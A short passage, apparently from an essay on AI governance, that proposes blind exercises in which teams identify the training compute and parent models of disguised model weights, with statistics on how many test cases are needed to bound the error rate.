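AI institutes could copy the nuclear laboratories' exercises. An organiser would train models with known compute and known parents, disguise some of them, and send the weights to several teams that do not know the answers. A team that judged all of its first 20 cases correctly could still have a true error rate of 14 percent, and it would need about 300 cases without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Institutes could afford to train 300 small models, but not 300 the size of Tern-2. For large models, they would need developers to lend unreleased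 versions with complete training records. Developers with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.
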